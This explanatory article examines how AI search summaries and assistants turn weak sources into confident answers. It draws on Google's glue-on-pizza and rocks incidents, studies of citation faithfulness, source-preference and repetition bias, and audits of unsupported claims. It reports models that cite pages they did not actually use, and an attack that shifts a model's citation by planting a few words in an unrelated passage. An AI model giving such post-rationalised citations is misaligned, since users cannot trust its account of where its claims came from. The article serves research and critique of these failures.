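# How AI assistants and search summaries turn unreliable sources into authoritative answers

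## How does a weak source become a confident answer?

An AI assistant is a chatbot that a person chooses to open and question, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok. A search summary is a short text that a search engine puts above its results without the user asking for it. The best known are Google's AI Overviews, which the company released to the US public in May 2024. Both assistants and summaries use a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue a passage plausibly, and both now often search the web before they reply. An AI answer is the text that either one produces.

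Google reported that AI Overviews had an audience of more than 2 billion in 2025. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States in March and April 2026. Google returned a summary for 64.7% of the searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest.

Older search results pages listed sites and left readers to choose among them. An AI search system does the choosing and most of the reading before the reader sees an answer. In that answer, a sentence from a government leaflet and one that began as a joke on a forum appear in the same typeface and the same even tone. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which one model cites a government health agency, another cites a personal wellness blog, and the two answers may look identical.

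### Laundering, misreporting and invention

Laundering means restating a claim from a weak source so that the reader can no longer see how weak the source is. The term is borrowed from money laundering, which hides where money came from. A program that summarises whatever it finds will launder claims without anyone intending it if some of its sources are weak.

Laundering a weak source looks much the same on the screen as misreporting a good source or hallucinating a claim. Suppose someone asks whether a herbal tea lowers blood pressure. If the AI answer repeats a claim from a tea seller's blog as plain fact, that is laundering. If a medical review reports a small drop in one short trial, and the answer turns this into "the tea lowers blood pressure", the model has misreported a good source. If the model produces the claim with no source to support it, that is a hallucination.

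Checking a citation can expose misreporting and hallucination, but not laundering. A careful reader who follows the link beside a misreported claim will find that the page does not contain it. A hallucination has no link, or links to a page about something else. A laundered answer matches the page it cites, so it passes the usual check, which is whether the page supports the sentence. Engineers call such an answer grounded, meaning that the pages it cites support it, but it is still false because those pages are false.

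The failures also occur independently of one another, as far as anyone has measured. Seo and colleagues used a language model, whose judgements they validated against human ones, to score 761,495 citations on three counts: whether the page's purpose suited the question, whether the type of source suited the subject, and whether the sentence reflected the page. Only 0.42% of citations failed on all three, the share one would expect if the failures were unrelated. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sites AI Overviews cite was largely unrelated to whether those sites supported the claims (11.0% of claims lacked support). A company can therefore improve its choice of sources without reporting them more accurately, and vice versa.

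### How readers judge a source

Source credibility is how much a source deserves to be believed on a given subject. It depends on the source's record, its expertise and the checks its statements go through, and it can vary greatly with the subject. In Seo and colleagues' scheme, a personal blog may be credible enough for an everyday cooking question but not for a medical one.

In 1951, the Yale psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss published an early experiment on the perceived credibility of sources. Students read articles on current disputes, such as whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. Those given the same side of a question read the same text, but it was attributed to a source they either trusted or distrusted. For the submarine article, these were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Both groups learned the facts about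 equally well, but immediately afterwards, the students who had seen the trusted name had moved further towards the article's view. Four weeks later that gap had closed, because the students no longer connected the claim with its source. They had at least seen the source at the start, whereas an AI answer can present a claim without showing where it came from.

Web pages give readers more information for judging a source than AI answers do, but readers often use it badly. When B. J. Fogg and colleagues at Stanford asked more than 2,500 people in the early 2000s to assess websites, nearly half of the comments concerned the look of the site. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, also at Stanford, later watched historians, students and professional fact-checkers evaluate unfamiliar sites. The fact-checkers did best and were fastest because they soon left the page and looked up what other people had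 written about its publisher. Wineburg and McGrew called this habit lateral reading.

Hiding a page's appearance in an AI answer is not purely harmful, because it also removes the polish of a slick fake. But lateral reading requires a name to look up and a reason to look it up, and an AI answer can supply the name in a small link while removing most of the reasons. Elliott (2026), in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, describes how a real company's fictional website, together with unreliable answers on Google, nearly persuaded an investigative reporter that an almost finished story had missed something major. Among the oddities, the phone numbers listed online for a multinational oil-storage company also belonged to a baklava caterer in Houston, a taxi service near Dallas and an obstetrics office. A summary of what the company does would be unlikely to include its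 phone numbers or show that other businesses shared them.

### From featured snippets to glue on pizza

Search engines were taking sentences out of context well before language models wrote the results. In 2014 Google began placing a featured snippet, a boxed extract chosen by software, above its results for many questions. In March 2017 journalists found that asking Google whether Barack Obama was planning a coup returned a snippet from a conspiracy site that treated the coup as a real possibility. Google's Home speaker read the text aloud as its answer.

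On a screen, a featured snippet quoted one page and showed that page's title and address beneath the quotation, so readers could see whose words they were. AI Overviews replace the quotation with new prose, often drawn from several pages. Google said in *AI Overviews*, a statement from the weeks after the launch, that the overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, but it gave no figure for either.

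Within days of the release of AI Overviews, someone typed "cheese not sticking to pizza" into Google, and the answer made the feature notorious after a screenshot spread on X. Landymore reports in *The Reason That Google's AI Suggests Using Glue on Pizza* that the Overview first said cheese can slide off a pizza for a number of reasons. It then suggested mixing cheese into the sauce and adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to make the sauce tackier.

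By 23 May, when Fortune (2024) covered the story, the glue answer was the leading example of many such blunders. People online had already matched its wording to a comment that a user called Fucksmith had left on the discussion site Reddit 11 years earlier, almost certainly as a joke. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* connected the comment with the yearly fee Google had agreed to pay for Reddit's data. Google called many of the examples in circulation uncommon queries, but Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* lists the query behind the glue answer among the straightforward searches that the older Google had handled perfectly well.

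### The route from question to answer

Google has not published a record of what its software did with that search, so the account below combines the company's general disclosures about its system with what anyone could see on the Reddit page. The system looks up information first, and the model then writes an answer using the results, an arrangement engineers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

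The system first turns the question into searches. Google's current guide for website owners describes "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related queries and runs them together. For a question about fixing a lawn full of weeds, the queries might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Each query has a slant. A search for the best herbicides will mostly turn up pages by people who like herbicides. Fan-out may be part of the reason why, in Xu and colleagues' data, 29.8% of the domains that AI Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. A reader who checks those results is therefore seeing a partly different set of sources from the ones the AI Overview cited. The pizza question was short and plain, so it probably needed little rewriting.

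In the next step, retrieval, the system searches for documents and passes extracts to the model. Google's version relies on the company's ordinary search ranking, which is supposed to weigh quality as well as relevance, but a highly relevant page can still be a very poor source. The Reddit thread was titled "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily", which matched the query almost perfectly but was no evidence that the advice in the thread was good. Pages slightly further down the ranking, some of which may contradict the ones at the top, never reach the model. The reader therefore cannot tell whether the question is settled or a dissenting page was ranked just too low to be included.

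The system next cuts the pages into passages, because most of a page is irrelevant to the question. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) used a typical setup in its experiments, with passages of about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and gave the model the five that best matched the question. This step loses more information than any other, because a passage contains only text. The site's design is gone, and the author, the date and other readers' votes remain only if engineers attach them as labels.

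A person visiting the Reddit page would quickly have seen reasons to doubt the glue comment. The thread was old and obscure, the comment had eight upvotes, and the commenter's username did not suggest any expertise in cooking. The commenter also claimed that the glue would add some flavour. The top comment, displayed above it, was the more sensible "Too much sauce, bro." It is not publicly known whether Google's system discarded these signals or passed them to a model that failed to use them, but the person asking about pizza saw none of them.

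The model combines the passages into one text. It rewrites several authors in a single style, which for most products is that of a helpful reference book, and it tends to drop their hedges. Seo and colleagues built their scoring around distortions of this kind, in which a claim loses a critical qualifier, is reversed, or is attached to side information that changes its meaning. The model can also hide disagreement by turning two contradictory comments in a thread into two items in a list of tips. Models tend to favour a claim simply because it appears several times in the passages, which is known as repetition bias. The glue suggestion appeared alongside advice about cheese and sauce that a cook might actually give, which made it seem somewhat more plausible.

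Finally, the system attaches links. In principle, one click takes the reader back to everything the earlier steps removed, including the thread, the handle and the eight upvotes. But the reader has to click, and the link has to lead to the place the sentence came from.

### When there is nothing good to find

Another of the May 2024 errors occurred at the retrieval step. When asked how many rocks a person should eat, Google produced an Overview on the health benefits of eating "the right rocks" for their minerals. The text originated in an article in the satirical newspaper *The Onion*.

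In its statement, Google attributed this to a data void, a query for which few or no reliable pages exist, so that whatever somebody has published fills the results. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term, and a 2018 report he wrote with the technology scholar danah boyd made it widely known. They were mainly worried about manipulators, who can exploit the voids that open around breaking news before reporters have written anything, or coin a phrase so that only their own pages will use it. The question about rocks is a more innocent case. Practically nobody had searched for it before the screenshots, and serious writers had seen no need to address it.

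The satire had also gained credibility before any model used it. A company that makes geological software had republished the article on its own website, so the system found a page about rocks from a company that works in geology. Google accurately noted that the Overview "faithfully linked" to one of the only sites that addressed the question, but linking to that site also made satire look like reliable information.

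Data voids troubled search engines long before AI answers, but readers can recognize a void in a list of links because the results are few, off the subject, or all from sites they have never heard of. An AI answer hides the void behind a paragraph as fluent as any other. The glue-on-pizza error did not come from a data void, since there is plenty of good advice on runny pizza, including in the thread the system drew on. Google classed that error separately, as a problem with forums, which it called a great source of first-hand information that in some cases leads to "less-than-helpful advice".

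### Memory and search

Landymore attributed the glue answer to training: a company trains a model on as much of the internet as it can get, and the model repeats some of the garbage. Google gave a conflicting account, maintaining that AI Overviews do not simply generate text from training data and that they display only information supported by top web results.

During training, a model processes documents once or many times and adjusts billions of internal numbers to predict text better. It doesn't record what it learned from each document. An answer from training data therefore has no source to display, includes nothing after the date when the training text ends, and blends everything the model has processed on the subject. A myth repeated on thousands of pages will usually influence the model much more than a joke that appeared once on an obscure thread. An answer from live search uses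 pages supplied to the model as it writes. It can include yesterday's news and link to its sources, but one bad page, possibly published only yesterday, is enough to spoil it.

The evidence suggests that the glue advice came through search rather than training. The thread's title closely matched the query. *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) relays a report from The Verge that, a few weeks later, a search for how much glue to add to pizza still brought up the same advice, now citing a *Business Insider* article about the fiasco. An article only weeks old is far more likely to have reached the answer through live search than through training.

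In many products, a reader cannot tell whether a given sentence came from a live search or from the model's training, and a single answer can mix the two. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites earlier studies in which AI search engines presented information from training without running a live search. Even when an answer includes links, the reader cannot be sure which sentences came from a search.

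### What a citation shows

A citation is correct if the page supports the sentence, and faithful if the model also used the page to write the sentence. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) give the example of a medical system that recalls a drug interaction from training and then cites a document that happens to confirm it. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and nothing on the screen shows that it is unfaithful. Settling on an answer first and finding a reference for it afterwards is usually called post-rationalisation.

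To find out how often this happens, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took questions that a model had answered from retrieved passages and picked a value, typically a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false value and asked the questions again. If the model gave the false value, it was using the passages, but if it gave the original, which the passages no longer contained, it was answering from memory.

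Abbas and colleagues found that, across six open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test came from the models' memory rather than the passages. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, about the same rate as for claims from the passages. Every one of these citations pointed to text that no longer contained the date. The researchers also ran a standard automatic checker, which judges whether a passage supports a sentence, but it identified the claims from memory no better than chance.

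The percentages depend heavily on the test's design. When the false date was only two to five years from the true one, the rate fell from 8.2% to 4.6% for one model and from 13.3% to 8.5% for another. An early version of the test left the passage titles unaltered, which roughly doubled the measured rates because a model could read the year from a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". The experiment also shows how strongly retrieved text influences answers. One mid-sized model could give the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases. This influence is the larger worry for laundering, because the model mostly repeats what it retrieves, even when it could answer correctly without it.

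Khan and Bhuyan tested whether they could change a model's citation while leaving the true source in place. Given five passages, their model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then copied four words of the model's own sentence, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the question again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. This method moved between 9.1% and 14.8% of citations on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a fourth set based on other web pages. The planted words don't mention the film, so they don't support the answer, and the passage that did was still available. They may have made the cartoon summary look a little like a source, though, and a hurried person might make the same mistake. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models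 that had undergone further training with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the model they had started from.

Van Dort and Heuss looked inside a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) for the mechanism that makes it cite a document. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then transplanted internal signals from one run to the other to see which of them switched citing on or off. Much depended on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. If "Uganda" appeared in both, the model carried forward something like a mark on the word, which made a citation more likely. The model's internal state as it wrote the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than one would expect if citing grew out of answering. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that answering and citing may run side by side, but they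 did not trace the answering process, so this remains a hypothesis about one model.

All three groups worked with small open models, the largest with about 14 billion parameters, while the products that most people use run on much larger models with more software around them. The effect of size is hard to guess. Within one family of models, Abbas and colleagues found that larger models answered from memory more often. But in about a quarter of cases, the largest model handled the conflict well by reporting the date in the passage, adding the date it had from training, and saying that the source appeared to be wrong. The smaller models almost never did this.

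These experiments also didn't compare a weak source with a strong one. Still, the results suggest that a citation could do worse than hide a claim's poor origin. A model that has absorbed a myth from many forum posts could state it and then link to a respectable page that uses the same names and vocabulary, making the myth look better sourced than it ever was on the web.

### What Google changed

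After the glue and rocks answers, Google announced more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, which should no longer trigger an Overview, and reduced the use of satirical and humorous content. It also limited user-generated content in answers where such content could mislead, restricted Overviews for types of query where they had not been helpful, and tightened its rules for health. Google complained, with some justice, about faked screenshots of Overviews on leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant, which had never appeared. The one error rate it published, less than one in every 7 million unique queries, covered breaches of its content policies, such as harmful or obscene text, so it has little bearing on how often Overviews repeat a bad source.

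Overviews also seem to have become rarer for a time. In June 2024, Roytburg reported a calculation by the marketing firm BrightEdge that the share of searches that showed an Overview had dropped from 84% to 15%. Google disputed the figures, saying BrightEdge's sample was unrepresentative. When *Fortune*'s reporters searched for pizza, cheese and glue that month, no Overview appeared.

Google's guide for website owners still lists forum discussions among the material its AI features can show, and in May 2026 the company began adding previews of online discussions and social media posts to AI answers. Budaraju (2026), in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, announced that links to such discussions would carry more context, such as the creator's name, handle or community, and that desktop users who hovered over a link would see the site's name or the page's title. These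 labels don't show a source's record or expertise, although in the case of the glue, the handle alone might have made readers doubt the advice.

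## How do language models decide which source to believe?

A search on almost any disputed subject returns pages that contradict each other. The model writing the answer can side with one page, blend several or report the disagreement. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), an early study of what influences this choice, used 238 contested questions and 2,208 paragraphs from web pages that took one side or the other. A page's relevance to the question strongly affected the models' answers, while features that people look for, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, had little effect. The study examined what the pages said but did not test the effect of who had published them.

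### Invented facts from invented sources

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tests how the source alone affects which claim a model believes. A model's training data contains opinions about *The New York Times* and may contain the disputed fact, so the researchers invented both the sources and the facts. They started from records of 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other things, and changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting records. In one pair, Sarah Kim has the same job, height and hair colour in both records, but her date of birth is 15 October 1986 in one and 14 August 1987 in the other. With no sources named, the models had no reason to favour either version, and they picked the altered details about as often as the originals.

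The invented sources were government offices (the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights), newspapers (the *Melvidra News Press*), private individuals (Matthew Chen) and social media users (@GrantedMortal7505). Each record was a small table with its source in the heading. The model then had to answer a question such as "What is the date of birth of Sarah Kim?" with A or B. Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. The models ranged from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

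Before a model produces a letter, it gives each possible letter a probability. The measure of source preference compares two of these probabilities:

source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 55% to option A, the 1986 date, when neither table has a source. The researchers then put the Civil Registry above table A and a social media user above table B, and the probability of A rises to 75%. That rise of 20 percentage points is the model's preference for the registry over the user. If the probability had fallen to 45% instead, the preference would be minus 10 points, in the user's favour.

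The subtraction removes the effect of anything else that inclined the model towards one answer. Many of these models also lean strongly towards the first or second table regardless of its contents, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. For a model that leans towards the first table, the probability of choosing the registry's date might rise from 90% to 94% when the registry comes first, and from 10% to 46% when it comes second. These rises also average 20 points. "Preference" here means only this shift in probability.

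### Governments above newspapers, newspapers above individuals

All 13 models favoured a record with a named source over one marked "No source available". Overall, they favoured government sources most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both governments and newspapers above both private individuals and social media users. No model had circular preferences, such as favouring governments over newspapers and newspapers over individuals but individuals over governments.

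The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. To check that the models weren't just reacting to a big number, Schuster and colleagues relabelled the circulation figure as an "Article ID", and the preference disappeared. A person's age, sex or academic title made only a small difference.

Most people would also trust a civil registry over a stranger for a date of birth. But Schuster and colleagues decline to recommend this order of preference as a standard for models, because lobbyists can capture institutions and an official account can keep people who know better from being heard. The order also doesn't account for expertise on a particular subject.

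### Saying it twice

The models' preference for government sources was easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues paired one government record with a conflicting social media claim and varied how that claim appeared.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift towards it | Which side the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| In two tables, from two different accounts | 33.9 points | Social media |
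| In two identical tables, both from one account | 30.0 points | Social media |
| In one table, with both accounts named above it | 6.2 points | Government |

Two accounts agreeing might be a reason to reconsider, but the models responded mainly to repeated text, and every one of them showed this repetition bias. Showing the same account's table twice produced nearly nine-tenths of the shift that two accounts with a table each did. Adding a second account to the heading of a single shared table produced less than a fifth. If the models had been counting sources, a second account should have had about the same effect whether it shared a table or had its own, and a second copy from the same account should have had none.

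Most models also chose a record marked "No source available" over a sourced one if the unsourced record appeared twice. Repetition had a stronger effect when neither side had a source, so the source names limited it somewhat.

One press release can appear on dozens of sites, and a search may return several of the copies. A model with this bias would treat them as extra evidence. However, the experiment used exact duplicates, and websites often reword what they copy. It didn't measure how strong the effect is when the copies are reworded.

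### The illusory truth effect in people

Repetition makes statements seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate the validity of 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. The students rated statements repeated across sessions as more valid than new ones, whether the statements were true or false. *CogBias* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found a moderate average effect of half a standard deviation, and notes that the effect persists even for statements people know to be false. The usual explanation is that a statement is easier to process the second time, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

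Schuster and colleagues suggest that repetition bias is a correlate of this effect. The outcomes are alike, but a student who sees a statement again after two weeks may well have forgotten where it came from, whereas the model is given both copies at once, each labelled with the same account. The experiment also doesn't show that ease of processing influences the model.

Other tests suggest that the resemblance is patchy. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four small models play social media users scrolling through five batches of posts, with one post appearing in every batch. Each model then rated the repeated claim and three new ones from 1 to 7. Repetition raised Gemma 3 4B's truth rating by 0.98 points and Qwen2.5 7B's by 1.01. But Qwen's importance rating for the claim rose even more, which looks like a general preference for familiar claims.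 Llama 3.1 8B's truth rating rose by only 0.10, and GPT-5-nano's did not rise.

Schuster and colleagues also included the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models among the 13 they tested. Repeating a claim barely changed Llama 3.1 8B's rating of it, yet the model favored the repeated table when two records conflicted. Repetition bias in one task therefore doesn't reliably predict repetition bias in another, and GPT-5-nano's result suggests that models don't necessarily show it in every setting.

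### Stated preferences and the option to abstain

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which sources they favoured, using questions like "Who would you rate higher in terms of credibility?" and no conflicting records to judge. They compared the replies with the models' behaviour when records did conflict, in 195 cases covering 15 contrasts between sources in each of 13 models. In 139 cases the stated preference pointed the same way as the behaviour and was significantly stronger. In 38 it was the reverse of the behaviour. The models also agreed with each other more when asked directly. Anyone who audits a model by asking it about credibility will therefore see clearer preferences than its behaviour supports.

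The models rarely abstained when given the option. When two equally plausible records conflict and neither has a source, the right response is that the question can't be answered. The researchers added "Can't be answered" as an option, and seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 3%. The highest was 59%, for Qwen2.5 32B. Naming the sources made little difference for most models, and nearly all kept the same order of preference among sources.

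### Reducing repetition bias

The simplest remedy is an instruction. Schuster and colleagues told the models to identify the sources behind each option and assess their credibility, adding that "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the bias, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original order of preference.

Further training worked better. The researchers made two copies of Gemma 3 4B, a frozen "teacher" and a "student" whose behaviour they could adjust. The teacher always received the two conflicting tables once each. The student received the same pair, and also a version with one of the tables repeated. Training then penalised the student for departing from the teacher's answer:

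loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The larger term trains the student to answer as though the second copy weren't there, while the smaller term keeps the student's other preferences close to where they started.

The training examples involved only newspapers and private individuals, and the researchers tested the trained model on governments and social media users. They also added a prompt about credibility. When a record with no source appeared twice and conflicted with a government record, the shift in preference caused by repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. With a repeated social media claim, the shift fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. Each training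 run took less than an hour on one graphics card.

These figures come from one of the smallest models in the study. Schuster and colleagues also note that deleting the duplicate table would have solved the problem in their artificial setting. Duplicates in real data are harder to spot, and deleting them without considering their sources could remove genuine corroboration.

The experiment differed from how AI systems ordinarily answer questions. The models read tables instead of prose and had to answer by picking a letter, without any step-by-step reasoning. They could not write that the sources disagreed. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

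Because the facts were invented, the models also could not use their own knowledge to judge the sources. Such knowledge offers limited protection, as Abbas and colleagues' altered dates suggested. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. After they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. In another test, the model was shown a wrong answer from other supposed AI agents before it replied. As the number of agents giving that answer rose, accuracy fell from 90% to 80% on facts where the model's knowledge of the surrounding subject was strong, and from 76% to 60% where it was weak. The test did not separate the effect of more agents from the effect of repeating the answer.

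### Named outlets and shops

When sources have real names, models' preferences for particular publishers affect which source they choose. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 3,855 news events. For each event, the models chose between three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names without changing the articles, the choices shifted with the names. Models chose an article with a right-leaning perspective more often when it carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect, and sometimes strengthened the preference.

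Some of this favouritism is sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers about health, but 19% of the time for papers about computer vision. Other results are harder to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano favoured Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that a model that relies so much on the form of a name may also be open to impostors who choose a similar one.

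Newer models show the same kind of preference in live searches. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on web searches for products, hotels and academic papers. It compared pairs of results in which one met every requirement the other met, plus one more. When a model selected only one of the two, it typically picked the worse result 68% of the time if that result came from a site it favoured and the better one came from a site it disfavoured. When the sites were reversed, the figure was 2%. Swapping the sites' names on otherwise unchanged product listings showed that the name itself accounted for part of the preference. GPT-5.6-Luna chose a product 27 percentage points more often when it was listed under the name of a shop the model favoured.

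Song and colleagues also showed how training could produce such a preference. They invented pairs of shops and trained three small models to choose the better of two products. In one version of the training, the better product came from a particular shop 80% of the time. When the trained models were then given two equally good products, they chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time. The shop's name had been a useful clue during training, and the models kept using it when it was no longer useful. The preference for government offices may have a similar origin, although nobody has traced it.

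### Two tests called AuthorityBench

Favouring authoritative sources helps only if a model can tell which ones they are. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) asked five open models to judge the authority of 10,000 web domains. They compared the judgements with PageRank, Google's original measure of a site's importance, which counts the links to a site and gives more weight to those from important sites. Qwen3 32B did fairly well from domain names alone. When it scored lists of ten sites, its ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with PageRank's, where 1 is a perfect match.

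Showing the models text from the sites usually made their judgements of lists worse. Qwen3 32B's correlation fell to 0.63, and the 8-billion-parameter version's fell from 0.67 to 0.29. The text helped, however, when the models compared pairs of sites with nearly equal PageRank. Yao and colleagues suggest that long extracts draw a model's attention to style and fluency, which have little to do with authority. If so, a system that shows its model a fluent passage and a small source label makes the judgement harder than necessary. In a small trial with 120 yes-or-no questions, selecting documents by the perceived authority of their web addresses raised Qwen3 32B's accuracy from 55% to about 70%.

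PageRank is an imperfect measure of reliability because it reflects a site's standing among other sites, not its accuracy. A respected specialist blog can score lower than a general news aggregator even when the blog's writers know far more about the subject.

An unrelated benchmark, also called AuthorityBench, tests how models react to citations. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) reports how seven models assessed true and false claims with a real citation, a fabricated one or none. Adding a citation raised the overall error rate in every model. The largest increases came when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim, with error rates rising by about 3 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 for GPT-5.4 mini and 22 for Llama 3.1 8B. The journal's prestige made no consistent difference, so an invented paper had about the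 same effect whether it was attributed to an obscure journal or to *Nature*.

Khurana and colleagues interpret this as a failure of reasoning under "authority pressure", but a model that simply deferred to citations would accept true claims more readily when they had one. For Claude, GPT and Llama, fabricated citations increased errors on true claims and reduced them on false ones, which is what one would expect if a citation made these models more likely to reject any claim. Some caution was reasonable, since half of the citations came from a different field from the claim. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both true and false claims. A journal reference alone evidently doesn't reliably make a model accept a claim.

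### The look of rigour

Language models find a figure much more persuasive when the source describes how it was reached. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, for a single figure based on a workplace discussion in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. One source sometimes described a plausible method and added statistics that could not be right. In one case, it reported a customer retention rate from a sample of 2,400 with a margin of error from 74.97% to 75.03%. A sample of that size would normally give a range about 3.5 percentage points wide, more than 50 times as wide as the one reported.

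When the models were asked to review this claim alone, they identified the impossible range at least 95% of the time, but in the discussion they mostly let it pass. Across all the scenarios, adding impossible statistics to the description of a method increased a source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called one such range "suspicious" in its reasoning but still decided to give the analysis "significant weight". Some of the other errors were harder to find. The models seldom spotted an impossible result in a marketing experiment even when they reviewed it alone, so in that case they may have lacked the skill rather than failed to use it.

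Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist naming the exact errors to look for. They scored each source's influence from 0, where the model's estimate matched the other sources, to 1, where it matched that source. For Claude Opus 4.5, the checklist cut the influence of impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.28, but it also cut that of valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50. The researchers conclude that such prompts make models more sceptical in general rather than more discerning. That conclusion seems too strong for GPT-5.4, for which the influence of impossible statistics fell from 0.48 to 0.26 and that of valid ones only from 0.58 to 0.54. However, someone using an AI search engine couldn't know in advance which errors to list.

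## How often do AI search answers rest on weak sources?

Xu and colleagues obtained 7,583 AI Overviews from their 55,393 trending searches, about half of which concerned sport and only 278 of which concerned health. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each overview into factual claims and compared each claim with the text of every page the overview cited. It found support for 89.0% of the 98,020 claims it checked. Another 4.1% conflicted with at least one cited page, and none of the cited pages mentioned the remaining 7.0%.

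One overview stated that the crewed Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, although a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another told readers they could buy tickets for the Coachella music festival from AXS, a ticket seller that none of its sources mentioned. An unsupported claim like this one may still be true, but readers can't confirm it from the links. Xu and colleagues checked the claims only against the cited pages.

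The true rate for these searches is probably below 11%. The researchers could not collect text from social media and video sites, so a claim that came from a YouTube video counted as unsupported. If those sites supported every claim counted as unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts were also hard to check, because Google supplied live temperatures and the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them. However, the check was lenient in accepting support from any page the overview cited, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page.

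The result also depends on whether one counts individual claims or whole answers. An overview made about 13 claims on average, and 58% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) cites a 2025 medical audit with a similar pattern. For GPT-4o with web search, the best system in the audit, about 30% of individual claims were unsupported, but nearly half of the responses contained at least one such claim.

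### Why support rates differ so much

Two other audits of AI Overviews produced much worse figures. The AI startup Oumi did one at the request of the *New York Times*, whose article The Star reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* The other, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), used health questions.

| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi | Agnoli and colleagues |
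|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55,393 trending searches | 4,326 short factual questions | 3,611 health questions |
| Collected | March–April 2026 | October 2025 and February 2026 | September 2026 |
| What they counted | Single claims | Whole answers that were correct | Statements with a citation |
| What had to support it | Any page cited in the overview | The linked pages, completely | A page cited for that statement |
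| Share without support | 11.0% | 37%, then 56% | About 43% |

Oumi's 56% is much higher than Xu and colleagues' 11.0% mostly because Oumi counted answers, while Xu and colleagues counted claims. Oumi treated a whole answer as ungrounded if the linked pages did not completely support it. By a similar standard, 58% of Xu and colleagues' overviews are ungrounded. That figure is close to Oumi's partly by luck, since the questions were different and Oumi's percentage covers only correct answers.

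That doesn't explain the health audit, which also counted individual statements. Agnoli and colleagues took their questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations for testing chatbots. Half of the questions were longer than 31 words, and some contained several turns of conversation. Support fell as questions required more medical detail, but only by about six percentage points from the simplest group to the most complex.

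The software that checked the statements made a larger difference. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, a small model that Oumi developed for this purpose, and it found support for only 47.1% of the cited statements. When people checked a sample of 100, they found support for 67%, while HallOumi found it for 54%. Correcting for this strictness raised the overall estimate to 56.7%, with a margin of error from 45.3% to 68.6%. Agnoli and colleagues report that HallOumi found 67% support in Oumi's own audit, which suggests that the health questions were harder for Google than Oumi's short factual ones.

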